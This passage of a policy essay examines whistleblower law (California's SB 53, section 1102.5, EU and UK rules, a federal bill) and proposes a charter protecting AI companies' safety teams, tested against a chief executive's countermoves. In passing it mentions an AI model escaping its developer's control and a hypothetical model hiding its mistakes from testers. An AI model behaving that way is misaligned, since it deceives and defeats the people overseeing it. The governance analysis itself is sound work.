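OpenAI backed down after Vox published some of the documents in May 2024. Kokotajlo welcomed its promise to change the policy, but Mowshowitz objected that the company had said only that it did not "intend to enforce" the agreements, which is different from cancelling them. Later managers could decide to enforce them. A former employee who had relied on the promise would probably have a good defence in court, but a cautious person might still stay silent.

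In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about a "right to warn". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

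Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, replied that this last request would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could itself be dangerous. His objection has merit, because a researcher who turns out to be wrong about a risk cannot take back what she has published. Legislators have mostly chosen a narrower rule that protects people who warn officials or someone inside the company.

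### Whistleblower law in California

Because US employment is usually at will, a safety researcher needs a statute that forbids the company's reason for firing her if she is to challenge her dismissal. In California the main one is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which bars employers from punishing employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). An employee is protected even if she is mistaken, provided she had reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law.

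Section 1102.5 does not cover a release that is dangerous but legal. Bullock and Arnold noted that Illinois already protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and they recommended similar protection for AI workers in California.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, partly closes this gap. It protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That describes most safety researchers but probably few members of an impacts team. The definition does not mention contractors.

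The danger must also be very large. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, the employee must reasonably believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. This means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The AI model must also have done one of three things:

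- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harms thousands of teenagers one at a time does not qualify.

A covered employee may take her warning to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. She may also report that the company has broken SB 53. The company may not punish her for these reports or use a contract to prevent them. A contract could probably still forbid her to criticise the company in the press, as long as it made an exception for the disclosures that the law protects.

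SB 53 gives employees better remedies than the inspectors general had in their case before Judge Reyes, who recognized their right but did not reinstate them. Once an employee shows that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate, independent reason. She can also ask for a temporary court order before trial. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

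Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This partly fixes the weakness in OpenAI's policy, which lets reviewers decide whether a safety concern reaches directors. But if a concern is about an imminent launch, directors might not see it until after the launch.

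Critics still consider the law too narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments reduced the number of people the law protects and weakened its safeguards. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticized the law overall but called it a step forward because it protects internal reporting and requires companies to tell staff about their rights.

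### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people, including contractors and former employees, who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Member states had until December 17, 2021 to write it into national law. The directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a release that is legal in California may be illegal in the EU. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects people who go to the press in some cases, such as when a breach creates an imminent danger to the public.

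Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, outside the EU. Since the late 1990s, British law has protected disclosures about dangers to health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give workers nationwide broader protection than SB 53 does. It would cover reports of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and it includes contractors and former employees. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or people with authority inside the company.

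A whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A whistleblower who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If she had earned $30,000 a month and won after 15 months without other work, the company would owe her $900,000 in back pay, before interest and other compensation. No contract could take away these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

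Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with three Democrats and two other Republicans on May 15, 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed the bill in a letter to the committee responsible for it. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action since the day the bill was introduced.

### One dismissal under three laws

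Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that a new model can break into hospital networks by itself. The model is due to launch in ten days, and no law forbids the launch because the model falls just below the danger threshold in the company's own safety framework. She warns her manager in writing, and then the state's attorney general. A week later, the company dismisses her over a late expense claim.

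Section 1102.5 probably does not protect her, because she reported a danger rather than a crime. SB 53 should protect her, because testing for such dangers is her job, an attack on hospitals could kill more than 50 people, and the law covers warnings to both of the people she told. The timing suggests that her warning contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the expense claim anyway, which will be difficult if other employees filed late claims and kept their jobs.

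Small changes to the facts lead to different results.

| Change to the case | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Federal bill, if Congress passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably no protection | Protected | Protected |
| The release breaks the company's own published framework | Protected | Protected | Protected, because of the danger |
| She works on the impacts team and warns that the chatbot worsens eating disorders | Probably no protection | No protection | Probably protected, if the danger is specific enough |
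| She is a contractor | Probably no protection | Probably no protection | Protected |
| She tells only a journalist or an outside evaluator | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. Even if it did, none of these three laws would clearly have protected those conversations. It is also unclear whether SB 53 protects a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because the committee belongs to the foundation, not to the company that employs the researchers. A court might accept that the foundation's directors have authority over the company's staff, but this is not written in the law.

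Proving the company's motive is hard too. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 would help an employee in such a dispute because it holds employers to a demanding standard of proof, but her concerns about child safety may not have involved a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

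Even a researcher who wins under SB 53 cannot use the case to stop the launch. The law protects her disclosure but not her research. If managers cancelled her next study and gave her chips to a product group, she could argue that they were punishing her for the warning. If they cancelled the study before she had found anything, there would be no disclosure to protect. A company can therefore avoid most whistleblower law by stopping awkward research before it produces findings, and none of these laws requires it to have a safety team.

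### How a safety framework becomes enforceable

SB 53 offers a less obvious way to protect the team itself. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. A company could list there the tests its safety team must run, the team's minimum computing power and the team's right to report to the board. Cutting any of these without changing the framework would then break state law, and employees who reported it would be protected.

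Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a researcher can provide evidence but cannot force a case. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly figures on reports from covered employees, which should give a first idea of how often people use the law.

A company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a major change and a justification, so the public may learn of the change only after it has taken effect. The first notice rule for inspectors general had the same weakness.

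Companies also have a reason to promise little if the law holds them to their own policies. Bullock and Arnold warned in 2025 that a whistleblower law covering only breaches of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Fines for breaking a framework create a similar incentive. Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53, a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older policy says that OpenAI works with outside evaluators, and it covers models used internally. The newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input", and it mostly covers released models.

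The newer framework relies on the older policy for release decisions, so a court might have to decide whether the older policy's promises are also enforceable. The newer framework also leaves out most internal models, which may be hard to defend because SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risks from a company's own use of its models.

SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition would cover a false claim that the safety team had finished its tests, but probably not a broken promise to give the team more chips.

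*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards but lets the government check their claims. The report also says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Who can enforce OpenAI's restructuring terms

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the obvious people to enforce the terms they obtained from OpenAI. California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware's are in a statement of no objection, which is less clearly a contract. Researchers and campaign groups are not parties to either document, so they probably cannot sue, but they can take evidence to the attorneys general.

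The terms give the attorneys general some help. OpenAI's foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own special voting rights. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorney general may also hire experts at the foundation's expense. These provisions could soon be useful, since OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier.

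The safety committee's right to approve the company's actions on safety comes from a separate contract, which OpenAI has not published. The foundation can presumably enforce that contract, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be on both sides of a lawsuit.

Delaware law also lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, but only if they own at least 2% of its shares. The foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, so 2% of the company must be worth at least $4 billion. Once a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, owning $2 million worth is enough. A stock market listing could therefore make OpenAI's mission easier to enforce in court, although most people who buy the shares will want profits.

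California's attorney general enforces the restructuring terms, collects the penalties under SB 53 and receives reports from covered employees. Having one office do all three makes it easier to connect a researcher's warning with a broken commitment, but it also makes enforcement depend heavily on one elected official's priorities.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

None of the three main federal bills on advanced AI is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

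| Bill | Main sponsor | Who would test models | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Testing, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for harm that models do to others |

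None of them would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's protections would remain in force. This was less certain in the summer, because the original FRONTIER Act aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bills' supporters have said little about protecting safety staff. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions penalties, incident reports and emergency powers, but not employees who raise concerns. Hashim and colleagues list no such protection in any of the three bills. Summaries often leave out employment clauses, so the bills may still contain some. In September, a coalition of safety groups sent the Senate its minimum demands in a letter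 published by ARI (2026). The coalition placed whistleblower protection outside that minimum, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

The bills could still help researchers indirectly. If binding standards made a dangerous release illegal, section 1102.5 would protect a Californian employee who reported it, whatever her job. Safety staff could also talk to government evaluators inside the company, who would probably count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, although METR does not. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

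The three bills and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current session ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

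## A model charter and how to test it

Until Congress passes a law, most of a safety team's protection has to come from rules its company adopts. In 2024 Caputo proposed modelling such rules on independent agencies like the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's governors are protected from dismissal, and it pays its costs from interest on government securities instead of asking Congress for money. For OpenAI's safety groups, Caputo proposed protection from removal, board approval of appointments, and a separate fund that did not depend on the company's continued growth.

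Caputo acknowledged that protected teams can slow decisions and use money that could otherwise go towards products that may do a lot of good. He accepted these drawbacks because a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public interest. But he thought AI companies would still need outside regulation, and that even good institutions might fail, as OpenAI's board did when it tried to remove Altman.

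After the Supreme Court's rulings of June 2026, the Federal Trade Commission no longer works as one of Caputo's examples, but the rulings do not limit what a company may promise its staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a supermajority before an agency acts, and a company can adopt the same kind of rule.

A company could also use Lisa Cook's case to decide what counts as cause for removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), whether misconduct counts depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the official's duties.

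### What a standard audit charter leaves out

Caputo did not draft any rules, but internal auditors' professional association, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), publishes a standard template, IIA's *Internal Audit Charter for [name of organization]*. It gives the board its usual control over the chief auditor's job, pay and budget, and lets the board meet the auditor without senior managers. Auditors have unrestricted access to the records and staff they need, and the chief auditor must tell the board about any interference. Auditors may not assess operations they were responsible for in the previous year. That rule would suit safety researchers who help to build safeguards.

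The template would still leave a safety team exposed. It sets no term of office, lists no causes for dismissal, doesn't stop the company from abolishing the department, and gives the auditors no right to publish. The board approves the charter and typically reviews it every year, so an ordinary majority of directors could presumably weaken any part of it.

Small changes in wording also matter. In a template for public bodies, IIA (2024) replaces the board's power to authorise the chief auditor's removal with a duty to "provide input to senior management". It also gives the board only input on the budget and omits the line about approving the auditor's pay. The IIA explains that some public boards lack the legal authority to do more. An AI company's board has that authority, so outsiders should be suspicious if its charter offers only "input" or "consultation".

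### The charter

Imagine an AI company with 45 safety researchers, 15 impacts researchers and nine directors. Three of the directors are executives, and six are outside directors, who do not work for the company. Three of the outside directors form the safety committee, which employs four analysts. The safety team uses 60 of the company's 1,000 units of computing power. The company's charter could read as follows.

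1. Appointment and removal. The board appoints a head for each team for a single term of five years. The chief executive may propose candidates but may not vote. Dismissing a head takes the votes of four outside directors, and the only causes are serious misconduct, lasting incapacity and a documented failure to do the work. The head receives the evidence in writing, has 14 days to answer it, and meets the outside directors without executives within another seven. If they vote for dismissal, an independent arbitrator has 30 days to decide whether the cause is real. The head keeps working until then, unless the safety committee finds a security risk. If the post falls vacant, a deputy whom the head has named takes over with the same protection. If the board has not appointed a new head after 120 days, the committee does so. The company may dismiss other researchers only with the head's consent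 or after a hearing before the committee.
2. Survival of the teams. The company keeps both teams. It publishes a list of the questions each team must study, with a responsible person, a schedule and a minimum amount of work for each. Four outside directors must approve any plan to move or cut a quarter of a team's posts within 12 months, or to divide its subjects among other groups. The company gives 30 days' public notice of the change.
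3. Reporting. The heads report to the safety committee, which approves their plans, reviews their work, sets their pay and meets them every month without executives. A serious finding goes to the product manager, the chief executive and the committee on the same day, in the same words. Nobody runs the final test of a safeguard they helped to build in the previous year. The committee settles disputes about resources and access within five working days. It may postpone a release by up to 30 days so that a team can finish a test or a dispute can end. A longer delay takes the votes of four outside directors.
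4. Resources. The safety team has 60 units of computing power for three years, with the same priority as product teams, and the board adds another year each January. The company transfers each team's yearly budget on January 1. The heads may fill approved posts without further permission. Only the committee may reduce any of this, except that in an emergency the chief executive may cut all research teams by the same percentage.
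5. Access. Researchers may open every version of a model, all test results, incident reports, records of internal use and release documents without asking. The company must explain any refusal in writing within two working days and copy it to the committee. Each team's reports list what it asked for and did not get. The company releases only the version that the safety team tested, or gives the committee a list of the differences. Named researchers may speak to outside evaluators under an agreed protocol. This clause overrides other company policies.
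6. Publication. A team may publish a paper 14 days after submitting it for review. The company may object only to dangerous technical detail, an unfixed security flaw, a trade secret, personal data or a breach of a named law. An outside arbiter settles objections within seven days, or within 37 if a possible danger needs a specialist's opinion. Twice a year, the company publishes the number of papers it changed, delayed or withheld, and the number of studies it ended early.
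7. Amendment. Changing this charter takes the votes of four outside directors and 60 days' public notice, which includes the heads' written opinions. No change applies to a head already in office, computing power already promised or a paper already submitted. The company repeats these terms in the heads' contracts and in its published safety framework.

The charter requires four votes instead of two-thirds of the outside directors because two-thirds would fall to three votes if two of the six resigned.

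The access clause includes records of internal use because written procedures can be misleading. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had documented procedures, but audits of the work itself found that people systematically failed to follow them. The paper proposes protecting the most sensitive material with time-limited access or "clean rooms", which are monitored workspaces for examining secret files. If auditors still cannot see technical evidence, they should give only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. For the same reason, the charter requires the safety and impacts teams to list what they did not get.

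### Different terms for the impacts team

The impacts team has its own head so that the head of safety cannot give up an impacts study to win an argument about a launch. Several other terms of the impacts team's charter also need to differ from the safety team's.

| Subject | Safety team | Impacts team |
|---|---|---|
| Required work | Tests before each major release | Studies repeated every year, so that outsiders notice if one is missing |
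| Reporting | Serious findings on the same day | The same for urgent harm to users; other findings every quarter |
| Resources | 60 units of computing power | Three units, and $4 million a year for surveys and outside data |
| Access | Models, tests and training records | Records of customer use with names and other identifying details removed |
| Publication | The finding, often without the method | The full paper, in most cases |
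| Protection for warnings | California's SB 53 and the contract | Mainly the contract, which should promise the same protection as SB 53 |

The contract matters more for impacts researchers because SB 53 probably covers few of them.

### Six moves by a determined chief executive

Suppose the safety team finds that a new model hides its mistakes from testers. The launch is 40 days away, and a follow-up test will take 20 days with 60 units of computing power. The chief executive wants to launch on time and tries one of six moves on day 0.

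| Move | Clause that applies | Who learns of it | Time to reverse it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the head | Appointment and removal | The outside directors, immediately | 21 days if they refuse, up to 51 if the arbitrator decides | A promotion that the head is happy to accept |
| Merge the team into product groups | Survival | The board, before voting; the public, 30 days before the change | None if the vote fails | Moving 11 people a year, one fewer than the rule covers |
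| Halve its computing power | Resources | The head, within hours; the committee, once the head complains | About a week | Frequent short interruptions that seem too minor to report |
| Restrict its data | Access | The committee, within two working days of a request | Seven working days | Records that the team does not know about |
| Hold back a report | Reporting and publication | The committee, which already has the finding | Up to 21 days for a public paper, or 51 if a specialist is needed | Pressure on the authors before they submit it |
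| Leave the headship vacant after a head's term ends | Appointment and removal | Staff and the committee, immediately | A deputy takes over that day; the committee can appoint a head after 120 days | A deputy who wants the permanent job |

The dismissal case could end 11 days after the launch. But the head is still at work, so the test can finish on day 20 and the committee can postpone the release if necessary. However, the head would spend much of that time preparing a defence, and other researchers might become more cautious after watching the case.

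With half the computing power, the test would take 40 days and finish on the day of the launch. If the committee restores the other half after a week, the test finishes on day 24. So the clause works in time if the head complains immediately.

The merger rule is easier to avoid. The chief executive could move 11 safety researchers this year and another 11 next year, which would remove nearly half the team without a vote. The list of required studies gives some protection, because the committee would see work falling behind. Adding a second limit, such as a third of the posts over three years, would be better.

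No clause can prevent all informal pressure. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. A chief executive might tell researchers who wrote a report that he admires their work and hopes they will "keep the bigger picture in mind". The charter doesn't forbid such remarks, and it would be absurd to ban them.

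A vacancy would last beyond the launch, so the team would depend on the deputy's courage. GAO recommends that acting inspectors general identify the particular threats to their independence and guard against them. At this company, the committee could decide on day 0 whether the deputy is a candidate for the permanent job. If so, another senior researcher should also sign the team's report on the launch.

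A chief executive with enough support from shareholders could also replace the outside directors. A charter adopted by the board cannot prevent this. The company would need a body outside management's control to choose some of the directors, as Anthropic's trust does, or a regulator able to enforce the charter.

### The same test without the access clause

The access clause is the weakest of the seven because researchers cannot ask for a record they have never heard of. Removing it also weakens some of the other protections.

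| Move | What changes without the access clause |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the head | The head may be unable to get the records that would disprove the accusation |
| Merge the team | The committee can count the tests but has trouble checking whether they are still any good |
| Halve its computing power | Very little, because the researchers can see that their own experiments are slower |
| Restrict its data | The team has no right to the data and may test an outdated version of the model |
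| Hold back a report | The team can still publish, but it may have nothing important to report |
| Leave the headship vacant | The deputy depends on product managers for information, and so has another reason to please them |

Without access, only the protection for computing power remains almost intact. A company that grants generous contracts and publication rights but no access has therefore promised much less than it seems to have. Access without those contracts and rights would be better but still poor, because researchers who could see everything might lose their jobs for reporting it.

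Removing the amendment clause would be worse in the long run. A simple majority of the nine directors could then repeal the charter, so the three executives would need only two outside directors to join them. With the clause, they need four, and the public has 60 days to object.

### What the charter costs

The charter could slow the company down. If a new model would earn $5 million a day, a 30-day postponement would delay $150 million of revenue, and the company would lose some of it permanently if customers went to a competitor. If the finding turned out to be wrong, the delay would have had no benefit.

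OpenAI's six months of safety work on GPT-4 included a risk assessment. Schuett estimates that an internal audit could have delayed the model's release by weeks or months if it had found flaws in that assessment. He argues that such a delay can benefit the company, and notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows that a rushed launch can be expensive, but a safety team looking for dangerous abilities might not have caught those mistakes.

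The charter would also impose smaller burdens every week. Engineers would have to answer questions and explain their records, which would leave less time for other work, including safety work. The charter limits these burdens by giving researchers direct access to most records and letting the chief executive make ordinary staffing changes without a vote. The remaining burdens seem reasonable for a company whose models could cause a catastrophe, but a small company that adapts other developers' models probably needs only a few of the clauses.

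### Who checks the safety team

A protected team can also do its job badly, and a strong charter may keep a mediocre team in place for longer without making it any better. The team might keep running familiar tests after they stop being useful, or spend its computing power on whatever its members find interesting. A team head who believes that nobody should build more powerful AI could look for a reason to delay every release. Schuett warns that the value of internal audit depends mainly on the people who do it, and that few candidates understand both auditing and AI.

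The charter contains some checks on the safety research team's head and on the committee. The head leaves after five years, and the committee reviews the head's work. The committee cannot postpone a release beyond 30 days without the votes of four outside directors. The board can dismiss a head for proven misconduct or for failing to do the agreed work, but it needs a way to tell whether a head has stopped doing good work or is doing good work that is inconvenient.

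In a peer review every 18 months, outside researchers could repeat a few of the team's tests and judge whether its plan covers the most important risks. The IIA template requires an outside assessment only once every five years, so a head of safety could serve a full term before the first one. An auditor of the kind proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* could do the peer review if it does not also sell services to the company.

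Complaints against the head are harder to handle. In government, a committee made up mostly of inspectors general handles complaints against other inspectors general and their senior staff. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) found that the committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025, sent 460 of them forward for review and completed 15 investigations. Many complaints may have been frivolous or about people outside the committee's authority, so these numbers do not show that it was too lenient. But one programme manager decided which were frivolous, and the committee's lawyers had stopped checking those decisions, although its own standards required them to.

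The investigations were also slow. The law allows 150 days, but the five that GAO examined took between 427 and 1,246 days. The longest would take up more than two-thirds of a five-year term. Committee officials said it was hard to find watchdog offices willing to lend investigators and prioritize the work.

In two of the five cases, the committee cleared an official of an allegation that its investigators considered proven, and its final report did not explain why it disagreed with them. The committee may have been right both times, and the five cases may not be typical, because GAO chose them by judgement. But people who see an official cleared by colleagues without an explanation will suspect favouritism.

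An AI company should therefore not ask its safety researchers to investigate the head of their own team. The safety committee is not ideal either, because it chose the head's priorities and may not want to admit a mistake. An eighth clause could require the committee to hire an outside investigator, who would report within 60 days. If the directors rejected the investigator's conclusions, they would have to explain why in writing. A second person should check every complaint that the first reader dismisses, especially since a hostile manager could bury a serious complaint among dozens of trivial ones.

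### A checklist for outsiders

Outsiders can judge part of a company's charter from public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows how much twelve companies differ on risk governance. The median company scored 20%, but a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each point would have scored 75%. None had committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

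| Question | Where to look | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the head of safety, and why? | Safety framework; board committee's charter | Outside directors, for listed causes |
| How long has the post been vacant in the past three years? | Company announcements; news reports | A few months at most, with a named deputy |
| Does the team still do the work it did last year? | This year's and last year's test reports | The same questions, with equal or better tests |
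| Can the head meet directors without executives? | Board committee's charter | Yes, on a regular schedule |
| How much computing power has the company promised? | Safety framework; public commitments | A number, what it is a share of, and when the team gets it |
| What could the testers not see? | Test reports; outside evaluators' reports | A list of refused requests |
| Who can stop a paper? | Publication policy | An arbiter outside management, on listed grounds |
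| Who can change these rules? | Safety framework and its earlier versions | Outside directors, after public notice and with reasons |

Vague wording in the answers makes it hard to prove that a company broke a promise. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. Some had also weakened their commitments between versions without a clear explanation, so it is worth saving a copy of each version.

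A company should get no credit for a question on which it has published nothing, because outsiders cannot hold it to a private rule. The questions about vacancies, continuing work and refused requests deserve the most weight because their answers depend on what the company has done. A company can answer the other five well just by publishing a good document.
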